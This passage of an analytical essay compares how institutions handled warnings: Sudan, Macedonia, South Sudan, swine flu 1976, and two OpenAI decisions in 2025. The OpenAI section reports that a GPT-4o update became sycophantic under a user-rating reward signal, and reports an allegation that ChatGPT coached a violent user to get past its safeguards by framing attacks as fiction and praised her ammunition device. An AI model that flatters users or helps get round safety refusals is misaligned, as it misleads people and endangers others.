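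The rule also penalizes warnings that work. If Yale had used its one warning in May 2024 and the resolution had then produced the pause, the city would still have been standing in July, so the warning would have looked like a false alarm. The lab would have had no warning left for the following year. Recipients can handle repeated warnings better by asking each time what has changed, how likely the attack now is, and over what period.

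Yale's team did not obey the instruction and warned about Zamzam in January 2025 and about El Fasher again in September, so the instruction alone cannot explain the outcome. It may have done more damage inside the Foreign Office if officials applied the same standard to what they sent to ministers, but public evidence does not establish whether they did.

### What the UN investigators found

In October 2023 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a British-led resolution setting up a fact-finding mission on Sudan. The mission reported on El Fasher on 17 February 2026. According to Mahjoub's *These atrocities in Sudan were entirely predictable*, it found that the RSF had carried out mass killings, systematic sexual violence and ethnic cleansing against non-Arab communities, and called these acts hallmarks of genocide. UN News' *Sudan* (2026) quotes a slightly more guarded phrase from the same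 report, "indicators of a genocidal path". The mission's second report, published in July, built on the first and again found that the atrocities bore the markers of genocide. The mission cannot convict anyone, and the International Criminal Court is investigating separately.

Estimates of the dead vary widely. Arab Center Washington DC reports up to 10,000 people killed in 48 hours, with another 40,000 civilians unaccounted for as of March 2026. Sheera reports more than 60,000 killed, and Monica Harding, an MP on the committee, cited an estimate of 60,000. People in the Chadian border town of Adré had told Harding that they expected 90,000 refugees after the city fell, but only 45,000 came. Much of the difference depends on what happened to the missing. Some are certainly dead, but others may be prisoners, in hiding, or in parts of Darfur where nobody is counting them.

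### Why Britain did not do more

Raymond's explanation is that two British governments put their relationship with the UAE ahead of the people of El Fasher. He blamed mainly ministers, and praised the atrocity prevention team, which he said had worked under political constraints. According to the news report *UK prioritised ties with UAE over averting mass atrocities in Sudan*, officials told him in May 2024 of "significant private pressure" from the UAE. At the hearing he admitted they had never said what the pressure was. He thought it would have taken little to change the UAE's behaviour, perhaps only a threat to shopping trips and beach holidays in Dubai.

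Chapman rejected this. She had not yet read Raymond's written evidence, which the committee had published that afternoon, but she said she would be surprised if it were so simple. She said that about 12 countries were interfering in Sudan, that Britain needed them to use their influence over the warring parties, and that a government that publicly accuses one of them may permanently lose its own influence. She also doubted that naming the UAE would have had much effect, and denied that the motive was money or trade.

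Neither Chapman nor Raymond disputes that the government chose not to make a public accusation, but they disagree about its motive and about what an accusation would have achieved. Chapman's argument resembles the one that UN officials made in Sri Lanka, except that they were protecting access to civilians and she was protecting influence over governments. It has the same weakness, because influence that a government never risks using may not save anyone. Her best example of quiet diplomacy is Ethiopia. She had raised the danger of war with Eritrea at every meeting with a minister, and war now looked less imminent, though she was careful not to claim that diplomacy had prevented it. Raymond's best example is the pause of June 2024, which suggests that the UAE responded to public pressure, provided that it came from the whole Council and seemed likely to continue.

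At the 2025 hearing, Harding also cited a Guardian report that British military equipment had turned up on Sudanese battlefields, and that Britain had approved more exports of the same type to the UAE after the Security Council received evidence of this. Chapman replied that the items included vehicle engines and targets, that Britain had sold them in the past and that others had diverted them. She did not believe Britain had broken its export rules.

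Ferguson accepted Raymond's account but thought it incomplete. In her experience, the Foreign Office had no strategy for preventing atrocities and no protocol specifying how much evidence should trigger a decision or who had to make it. The specialist team was too junior and easy to sideline, and some members of the Sudan team disliked the idea of atrocity prevention. When a crisis approached, officials habitually asked for more evidence, and nobody faced consequences for hesitating. She did not believe a shortage of resources explained the choice of the least ambitious option.

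The evidence is at least partly against her on that last point. Officials told ICAI that they lacked the staff. After the city fell, the government enlarged its Sudan teams, and ICAI's 2026 follow-up found that it had then taken up more of the options in the 2024 paper. ICAI reported that the extra staff appeared to have made previously constrained work possible. But the government added them only after the massacre, so priorities mattered too.

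The United States is a harder test for the argument about protocols, because it already had them. Raymond told the committee that after Rwanda the Americans created a procedure for atrocity alerts and linked it to the State Department's channel for dissent outside the chain of command. He said American law also makes the Secretary of State responsible for deciding whether atrocities are taking place. In January 2025 the Secretary of State formally determined that the RSF had committed genocide, a word governments had avoided in 1994. El Fasher fell nine months later. Such procedures can make someone decide and record the decision, but a government may still be unwilling to confront an ally.

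A third explanation comes from a whistleblower who, Mahjoub writes, accused the Foreign Office in 2025 of censoring internal warnings of imminent genocide. If that is true, some warnings never reached anyone who could decide what to do, and officials might have removed them to protect the UAE or because they disliked the subject. Chapman said she would be very concerned if officials were second-guessing ministers in this way. But censorship cannot fully explain the failure to act, because Raymond had briefed Lammy's own staff by telephone.

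The government also argued that it had tried to act and that others had blocked it. Foster told MPs in 2025 that her department had at different times proposed ways of protecting civilians but could not get them through bodies such as the Security Council. She also accepted that it was not doing enough. Chapman said that prevention seemed to be "beyond the international community's ability at the moment". Given Russia's veto, this is a good defence for not sending a protection force, but it does not cover what Britain could have done alone, such as announcing in January 2025 that Zamzam was about to be attacked.

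The UAE therefore best explains why ministers said so little about the RSF's backer, while Ferguson's account and the shortage of staff best explain the options paper. In both cases, people in the Foreign Office had heard the warning and many believed it, but no decision followed.

### 2026: El Obeid

After El Fasher, the government's response, *Independent Commission for Aid Impact's review of UK aid to Sudan*, accepted ICAI's recommendations in full. In February 2026 Britain launched a coalition of states to prevent further atrocities in Sudan. The coalition's first big test was El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, which the RSF was attacking with drones and artillery. About 500,000 residents and 100,000 displaced people were living there.

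This time the warnings came early, from international bodies and a senior official. On 20 June the Security Council expressed concern about an imminent risk of mass atrocities and demanded that the RSF halt its assault, as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reported. The Human Rights Council ordered an urgent investigation, according to Darfur Women Action's *Sudan Update* (2026). In July the deputy prosecutor of the International Criminal Court told the Security Council, "We cannot say we did not know," as quoted in Arab News' *Why fears are growing that Sudan's El-Obeid could become the next El-Fasher* (2026).

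Will Hines, the Foreign Office's humanitarian director, told the June hearing that early reports from the field had led to specific instructions to British posts and to talks with Egypt and the UAE. He called this "clearly a better model". Raymond welcomed the warnings but wanted Britain to name the suppliers of the RSF's drones, announce consequences and plan for a mass exodus from El Obeid, which had only one road out. Chapman said the government had set out consequences publicly at the UN the week before, but she still would not name the UAE.

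At the end of June the Yale lab did not share the general alarm about El Obeid. It did not assess that conditions there resembled those before the massacre in El Fasher, and it could not verify that the RSF's build-up pointed to an imminent attack. Arab Center Washington DC adds that El Obeid lacks El Fasher's sharp ethnic divisions and history of genocide. The Yale lab's dissent is good evidence that it had not been raising alarms without good reason in 2024 and 2025.

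The fighting then turned in the army's favour. On 26 July Hendawi reported in *Sudan's army seizes town in Kordofan, easing pressure on besieged Al Obeid* (2026) that the army had secured a vital supply route to El Obeid, although local sources in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) disputed that the road was open. The next day the RSF's leader told his fighters to consider themselves "unleashed", according to AFP's *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026). By 13 November the army claimed to have taken a town in West Kordofan, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Army Says It Has Taken Khuwei Town* (2026). This suggests that the front had moved away from El Obeid and that the army still held the city.

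The feared massacre had apparently not happened, but it is hard to attribute this to the warnings. They may have made the RSF or its backers more cautious. Or they may have been wrong that an assault was imminent, as Yale suspected, and the army's victories explain the result without diplomacy. Most of the statements concerned what the RSF would do if it took El Obeid, but its drones were already hitting power stations, water points and fuel depots there. The drones were still killing civilians in the city in mid-October, when the Security Council met again on Sudan (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)).

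## Warnings that were acted on

The five atrocity cases all ended in mass killing, so they cannot show whether ambiguous evidence, divided governments and fear for the safety of troops caused the failures or are just as common when institutions act. UN bodies acted on signs of danger in Macedonia in 1992 and in South Sudan in 2013. The American government acted in 1976, when it tried to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that did not happen.

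### Macedonia, 1992

Macedonia left Yugoslavia in 1991 without a war. It bordered Serbia and had a large Albanian minority, and Albanians were the majority in the neighbouring Serbian province of Kosovo. On 11 November 1992 Macedonia's president, Kiro Gligorov, asked the UN for observers because he feared that the fighting elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia would affect his country. A UN team visited and proposed a small force along the borders with Serbia and Albania. Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali endorsed the proposal on 9 December, and the Security Council authorised the force two days later.

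According to the United Nations (1999), the plan allowed for up to 700 troops, 35 military observers and 26 police monitors. Their job was to watch the borders, report threats and make the country more secure by being there. They could not have stopped an invasion. The United States added about 300 soldiers in 1993, and by 1998 the limit had risen to 1,050 troops. This was the first UN peacekeeping mission with a purely preventive mandate.

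Gligorov's request was much vaguer than Dallaire's cable. It concerned the possible effects of wars elsewhere, and there was no informant, date or plan of attack. If the Council acted only on clear evidence, it would probably have refused the request.

Agreement was also easy because the government wanted the troops, so nobody had to argue about sovereignty, although the government had not yet consented to the police (United Nations, 1992). The UN also already had about 14,000 soldiers and support staff in Croatia and could send the first one or two companies from there, The Independent reported at the time. The newspaper also reported a widespread fear among Balkan experts that war in the region would draw in Greece, Bulgaria, Albania and Turkey. Greece and Turkey were both in NATO, so powerful states stood to bear a much larger share of the loss than they did in Rwanda. Acting therefore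 made sense for them at a lower probability of harm.

War did not spread to Macedonia while the force was there. By November 1995 the Secretary-General was reporting that the mission had achieved its main objective. Jentleson (1996), in *Preventive Diplomacy and Ethnic Conflict*, also counted Macedonia as a relative success, but he warned that any such judgement depends on guessing what would have happened otherwise, and that a success may not last.

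Even if outsiders did prevent a war, the troops may not have been the main reason. George H. W. Bush's administration had warned Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević against violence in Kosovo, and European observers and private organisations were also working in Macedonia. Gligorov thought the American soldiers mattered most, as a signal to anyone who wanted to destabilise the region. Perhaps nobody would have attacked anyway, since Serbia was already deeply involved in two wars and few Serbs lived in Macedonia.

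The Council routinely renewed the mission for six months at a time. In February 1999, with fighting under way in Kosovo, Annan and the Macedonian government both wanted another six months. Thirteen Council members voted in favour, Russia abstained and China vetoed. China's delegate said that the situation had stabilised and that peacekeeping should not be open-ended. Macedonia's recognition of Taiwan the month before probably explains the veto better. But China's stated reason is hard to refute, because people would expect calm whether the troops were preventing violence or had never been needed.

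The peacekeepers' departure did not settle whether they had prevented a war. Serbia did not invade in 1999, but thousands of NATO troops were in Macedonia by then. In 2001 Albanian insurgents fought the Macedonian government for several months, but this was a different war from the one people had feared in 1992.

The deployment could still have been a good decision even if the troops probably made no difference. It cost about $50 million in the year to June 1997. If a year's presence reduced the chance of war by one percentage point, the UN was paying about $5 billion for each war averted. The war in Bosnia killed around 100,000 people.

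### South Sudan, December 2013

The UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS) had been in the country since its independence in 2011. On the evening of 15 December 2013, soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir began fighting soldiers loyal to his former deputy, Riek Machar, in Juba, the capital. Kiir is Dinka and Machar is Nuer, and armed men were soon killing civilians because of their ethnicity.

Hilde Johnson, a former Norwegian minister, led the mission. In Al Jazeera's *Q&A*, she recalled that security staff messaged her in the early hours of 16 December that about 500 people were at the gates. She decided immediately to let them in. The mission had a mandate to protect civilians, she said, and she had resolved not to repeat past cases in which gates stayed closed.

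Johnson had also prepared for this. In April 2013 she approved guidelines on what to do if civilians sought safety at a base (UNMISS, 2013). More than 5,000 people had already come to the base in Wau in December 2012, and groups had arrived at the one in Pibor on more than six occasions since October. The guidelines discussed Srebrenica, which had left peacekeepers reluctant to create protected areas they could not defend. According to the guidelines, attackers were unlikely to overrun a UN base in the same way, but the mission had to be ready anyway.

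The guidelines left the decision to someone who could make it in time. The military commander at each base was to judge whether his troops could protect the civilians and whether to let them in, consulting the mission's leaders first only "if circumstances allow". In Rwanda, by contrast, UN headquarters had ordered Dallaire to do nothing until it sent guidance. The guidelines also called for every base to have a contingency plan covering how many people were likely to come, a defensible perimeter, latrines and water. Once people were inside, no one could force them to leave.

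Johnson's order therefore confirmed authority that her officers already had. Her deputy, Toby Lanzer, told Radio Tamazuj in *Peacekeeping under attack in South Sudan (I)* that people could take such decisions locally.

The policy was cautious in other ways. Staff were not to invite civilians into the base and were to prefer sheltering them in a protected area beside it. Civilians could enter only if they faced death, serious injury or other grave abuse and had no other practical protection. Planners expected to provide basic relief to several thousand people at most, for about 72 hours.

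Far more people came, and they stayed. A week after the fighting began, about 40,000 people were sheltering in UN bases and other locations, according to Army Recognition (2013). UNMISS (2014) put the average number of people on its bases up to early April at 75,000. Radio Tamazuj's *UNMISS to shift civilian protection strategy beyond bases* reports that the total later passed 100,000, in eight bases.

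Opening the gates was dangerous. On 19 December some 2,000 armed Nuer youths surrounded the small base at Akobo, where Dinka civilians had taken refuge. Dabanga reported that they killed more than 20 of the civilians and two Indian peacekeepers. Lanzer thought many more people would have died if the peacekeepers had fought back. The attack gave officials a reason to close the gates at other bases, but those gates stayed open. Within days the Security Council roughly doubled the force, according to Scoop's *Security Council Doubles UN Peacekeeping Force in South Sudan*. In 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the Council had cut the mission there by about nine-tenths.

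Refugees International's *Lifting the Siege in South Sudan* credits the decision with saving tens of thousands of lives. Nobody can know the exact number, since some people would have escaped another way, but the claim is much easier to believe than similar claims about Macedonia because the killing had already begun outside the walls. That also made the warning easy to understand, because frightened people were standing at the gate and nobody needed an analyst to explain why. The mission did not prevent the war, or the killing of people in Juba who never reached a base.

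### The same mission in July 2016

In July 2016, government and opposition forces fought in Juba again, and UNMISS performed badly. Ban Ki-moon ordered an inquiry under Patrick Cammaert, a retired Dutch general. He sent the Security Council a summary of its findings in *Letter dated 1 November 2016 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (Ban, 2016).

There had been plenty of warning. Under the peace deal, more than 1,200 of Machar's fighters had moved to a site less than a kilometre from UN House, the mission's headquarters. Johnson's successor had strongly objected, but the mediators thought the arrangement a necessary compromise. In the following weeks the mission saw timely and accurate signs that fighting would resume nearby. Cammaert found that it had still not properly prepared for three foreseeable problems, all of which occurred: displaced people living beside the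 headquarters tried to get inside it, the government restricted the mission's movements, and UN House was caught in the crossfire.

On the afternoon of 11 July, government soldiers broke into Terrain camp, a private compound 1.2 kilometres from UN House with about 70 civilians inside. They robbed, beat and raped people, and killed one. Residents immediately alerted the mission. Its operations centre repeatedly asked for a rapid-reaction force, but all four national contingents (China, Ethiopia, India and Nepal) replied that their troops were fully committed. South Sudan's highest-ranking general provided an officer to help a UN team through the checkpoint, but no team came.

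By about seven in the evening, South Sudanese security officers had brought out most of the residents but left behind three foreign aid workers, all women. One of them called UN security later that night. The officer who answered was dismissive and did not call back when her credit ran out. A private security company picked the women up at about seven the next morning.

The contingents' answer was partly true. Tanks and helicopter gunships were fighting near the base, two Chinese peacekeepers died, and bullets or shells hit 182 buildings in the compound. But UN House had more than 1,800 infantry. Cammaert blamed a lack of leadership and a confused command that gave contingents conflicting orders. The operations centre could ask for troops but had no authority to send them.

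The mission's job was harder in 2016 than in 2013. Soldiers could open the gate in 2013 without leaving the base, but a rescue in 2016 meant driving past hostile government troops. The rescue also needed more people to agree. In 2013 an order from Johnson or the commander at the base was enough. At Terrain any contingent could have agreed to go, but nobody made one of them go. Neither ignorance nor a weaker mandate explains the difference between the two years.

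The success of 2013 had also become a burden. The mission had planned to shelter displaced people for 72 hours, but two and a half years later about 27,000 were living next to UN House. Cammaert described such sites as small cities that no peacekeeping mission could properly protect. Ban dismissed the mission's Kenyan force commander, and Kenya withdrew its troops in protest.

### Swine flu, 1976

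In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One died, twelve more fell ill, and blood tests suggested up to 500 had caught it. The virus resembled the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. It was passing from person to person, and hardly anyone under 50 had any immunity. The warning was credible, but by March nobody had found the virus spreading among people anywhere else.

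Most of what is known about the government's response comes from *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next administration commissioned. On 10 March a panel of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though nobody said a number aloud. They agreed that manufacturers should start making vaccine. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

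David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote to his superiors that a pandemic was a "strong possibility" and that the choice was "go or no go". He proposed making enough vaccine for the whole population and injecting everyone within about three months. The decision to manufacture had to be made within about two weeks, because the vaccine is grown in eggs and producers had to secure a supply. The decision to vaccinate could have been made later, but Sencer put both in the same proposal.

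The estimates became more alarming as they moved up through the government. The Secretary of Health, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. An aide to President Gerald Ford remembered thinking that they could not reject Sencer's memorandum because it would leak, and called it "a gun to our head". On 24 March Ford gathered leading scientists and asked if anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, though one of them later regretted staying silent. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, less than six weeks after the CDC identified the virus.

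The argument for deciding everything at once was serious. A vaccine takes two weeks to work, and air travellers could carry influenza across the country in less time. Officials also dreaded explaining why people had died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Sceptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated their populations within two months of a second outbreak, but two months might have been too slow.

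The bet was defensible. If there was a 2% chance of a pandemic and a 2% chance that it would kill a million people, as Mathews feared, the expected toll was 400 deaths. If vaccination prevented half of them, a programme costing $135 million would save 200 lives at about $675,000 each. If both chances were 20%, it would save 20,000 lives at less than $7,000 each. Antibiotics would probably have kept the toll below a million, but the calculation also leaves out deaths from milder pandemics.

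The plan's weakness was that nobody had said what would change it. Vaccination began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and manufacturers' legal liability. By then more than seven months had passed without another outbreak, which should have considerably lowered everyone's estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Officials had reconsidered parts of the programme in June and July, but they had never written down the assumptions behind it, so they had little to check. Ford kept hearing that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown, which was as true in August as in March.

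In late November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. A state official phoned the CDC, which was not interested in a single case. He searched the medical literature, found earlier reports of the syndrome after vaccination, and felt he was "sitting on a bomb". More cases followed within days, and the CDC began to investigate. On 16 December the government suspended the programme. Some experts doubted the link, but patients had to sign a consent form, and nobody could yet tell them how large the risk was.

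The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Officials soon estimated that vaccination carried a risk of about 1 in 105,000 of Guillain-Barré syndrome and 1 in 2 million of death from it, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have manufactured the vaccine immediately but started injections only after a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. This would have cost nearly as much, because the vaccine made up most of the budget, but it would have spared 40 million people an unnecessary injection.

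### Small steps and lost credibility

In Macedonia and South Sudan, the UN took limited steps using resources it already had nearby, which were troops in Croatia and guarded compounds in South Sudan. In each case, someone with clear authority wanted to act, and nobody had to prove that a massacre was coming or agree on what to call it. The Security Council also had to review the Macedonian mission every six months, whereas the swine flu programme continued unless someone stopped it. Regular expiry is also risky, because it eventually allowed a single veto to remove the troops from Macedonia just as the situation in Kosovo was getting worse.

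Memories of earlier disasters helped too. Johnson had closed gates in mind, and the Council could see what had happened in Croatia and Bosnia. But a vivid memory makes people readier to act whether or not the new danger resembles the old one. Sencer and his superiors were thinking of 1918, and several had heard terrible stories about it from their families.

The swine flu programme damaged careers and reputations. The next administration replaced Sencer, newspapers called the programme a fiasco, and a television reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. If the CDC was right that time, people could die because of the delay. Jentleson notes that an intelligence analyst who raises a false alarm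 may also be labelled as someone who cries wolf, which harms his career, so he has a reason to keep the next warning to himself.

The extent of the institutional damage is less certain. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote only a year after the programme ended, and their evidence came mainly from officials, scientists and journalists in and around Washington. They thought the effect on the general public was small and might even have been positive, because millions of people had heard of influenza vaccination for the first time.

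They also blamed much of the damage on the way Sencer had promoted the programme. If he had told the public that the chance of a pandemic was perhaps 10%, he would have been saying that there probably wouldn't be one. Instead he spoke of a strong possibility and pressed for everyone to take part, so an uneventful winter looked like proof that the experts had been wrong.

A second decision about the same vaccine went much better. In late January 1977 an ordinary strain of influenza broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only vaccine available against it also contained the swine flu component, so the government had withdrawn it. Joseph Califano, the new Secretary of Health, called in a wider group of experts and opened their discussion to the press and the public. He had meant to exclude television cameras, but one network set up without knowing this and his staff let it film. The experts advised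 him to release the vaccine only to people at high risk, such as the elderly, and he did so the next day. Newspapers that had mocked the original programme praised the decision, less than two months after the programme collapsed.

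## OpenAI, 2025: a model release and a violent user

OpenAI made two decisions in 2025 that it later regretted. In April it released a new version of one of its models although some of its testers had doubts. In June it banned a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence, but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of the first decision within days. Much of the evidence about the second comes from unnamed sources and people suing the company.

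### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, which means it told people what they seemed to want to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

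OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. Developers refine a chatbot by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model towards the answers that score well. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

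Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers, experienced staff who spend hours talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for some time, but no pre-launch test measured it.

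OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update because of these subjective doubts, and it chose to release it. In its account, OpenAI attributes the decision only to "we", so the public does not know who made it or whether the testers had a chance to argue their case.

The programmer Simon Willison commented that the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). The A/B result was also almost no evidence about whether the testers were right. People give good ratings to a model that flatters them, so the result would have looked positive either way. Staff could have noticed this by asking what each metric would show if the testers had found a real problem.

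It would be unfair to say that OpenAI ignored a credible warning. The testers had enough access and experience to be taken seriously, but "slightly off" does not specify any harm, and it is much easier to read sycophancy into the remark in hindsight. The remark was too vague to justify cancelling the release, but it could justify a few days of checking. Staff could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and looked for a pattern. OpenAI's account describes a choice between launching and withholding, much like the "go or no go" that David Sencer put to his superiors over swine flu. It mentions no deadline that ruled out a short delay.

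The company corrected the mistake quickly. It finished the rollout on Friday and watched users' reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse its decision more easily than most institutions in the earlier cases because it ran the model on its own computers and needed nobody else's consent. But it could not undo the effects of any advice users had already followed.

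OpenAI also changed its release rules. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered misuse by malicious users, and staff used measures of deception or hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) mainly to track progress. OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch and to treat problems like deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking one, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

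OpenAI's process for approving launches now formally includes testers' doubts. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt must be to stop a launch, or who must respond to it, so a tester with a vague doubt still has to persuade whoever approves the release.

### An account banned in June 2025

Two months later OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to refer it to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it.

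The details of the debate come from anonymous sources. According to The Decoder, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* article, Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios over several days, about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, and management decided against it. The British Columbia government makes a stronger allegation in a lawsuit, which no court has tested. It alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge, and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

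The two versions differ on where the failure occurred. If the province is right, the reviewers believed the warning and their superiors decided not to act on it. O'Leary wrote only that "we" did not identify credible and imminent planning, which would mean the company never fully believed the warning. Both could be true if the reviewers and their managers disagreed.

After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she opened a second account, and the company's system for catching returning users missed it. OpenAI found the account only after the authorities had made her name public.

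On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Provincial officials say the company met them on 11 February without mentioning the earlier flag, and asked for a police contact only the next day, according to *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

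Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* made the June debate public. Solomon called the decision not to inform police "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa (The Express Tribune). He said ministers left the meeting disappointed by the lack of concrete changes, and the justice minister threatened legislation (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

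### "Imminent and credible"

OpenAI had a threshold for calling the police, but its published wording varies. A spokesperson quoted by The Decoder said the account did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical ...". The Standard quoted a company statement about a "credible or imminent plan", and O'Leary wrote of "credible and imminent planning".

If a threat has to be both credible and imminent, a serious threat with no date attached does not qualify. A reviewer looking for a plan will want to see a target, a weapon and a time, but a person can be a serious risk without typing any of those into a chatbot. Outsiders cannot tell which version of the standard the reviewers applied in June without seeing their instructions.

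Either way, this standard is much higher than the one for a credible warning, which only has to be worth checking. The chats probably met the lower standard, since OpenAI's reviewers considered telling the police about them.

Imminence is the harder part of the test to defend. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who judged in June that nothing was imminent may have been right. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of committing a mass shooting during the next year, spread evenly, which is about 0.1% in any given week. A reviewer who considers only the coming week will never refer her, although a 5% risk of a mass shooting is enormous. The British instruction to warn only once about El Fasher, and only when sure, had the same defect. Imminence is a poor test for deciding whether anyone should look into a user, though it is a sensible one for deciding whether to send armed officers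 to a house tonight.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and now accepts that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It also consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new protocol if it found the account today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

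O'Leary dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so some of the changes probably preceded the attack. If OpenAI was already using the looser test by January, applying it to accounts that reviewers had recently debated might have led the company to refer Van Rootselaar before the attack. O'Leary's letter did not mention any such review. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP.

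Doubts about the protocol continued inside the company. AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Violence-Reporting-Failures-May-2026* (2026) describes employees raising alarms over failures to tell police about users who planned violence. This account also relies on unnamed sources.

### The law and the lawsuits

In June 2025, no Canadian law required a chatbot company to report a user's violent statements to the police. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort (2026) treats the case as evidence that the law on reporting online threats has gaps that need filling. Owen and Hayes (2026) of McGill University urged ministers to include chatbots in Canada's planned online harms law in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney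 general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

Meanwhile the victims sued in California, where OpenAI is based. By September 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province filed its own suit on 21 September. Premier David Eby said the new claims were filed because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

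OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also denies that it had a duty to warn. In many American states, a psychotherapist must act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI says it has no such special relationship with its users. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI can deny a legal duty and still choose to refer more users without contradicting itself, but the plaintiffs will surely point out that it now says it would report the user in the Tumbler Ridge case.

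The chat logs are important evidence for both sides. *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and that it praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. OpenAI responded that the plaintiffs quote the logs selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company also says that after a run of cautious answers, she complained about the newer model, said she would use other AI tools, and cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%.

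Those figures help OpenAI rebut the claim that its chatbot aided her, but they do much less to show that it had no notice of the danger, since 1,800 refusals to one user are themselves a sign of danger. A fair judgement would require knowing how many of the refusals concerned violence and how many came before the ban.

OpenAI tried to keep the logs secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal, noting that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for one (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She ordered the court documents released on 8 December, with advice on weapons and explosives withheld. She has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

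### The case for a high threshold

A company that reads people's conversations and reports them to the state can do a lot of harm. Users tell ChatGPT about fantasies, quarrels and suicidal thoughts, and some write violent fiction. If they expect to be reported to the police, those who most need to be pointed towards help may stop confiding in it. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* frames the problem as protecting privacy from both corporate and government surveillance. O'Leary likewise wrote that the vast majority of users use the company's tools responsibly.

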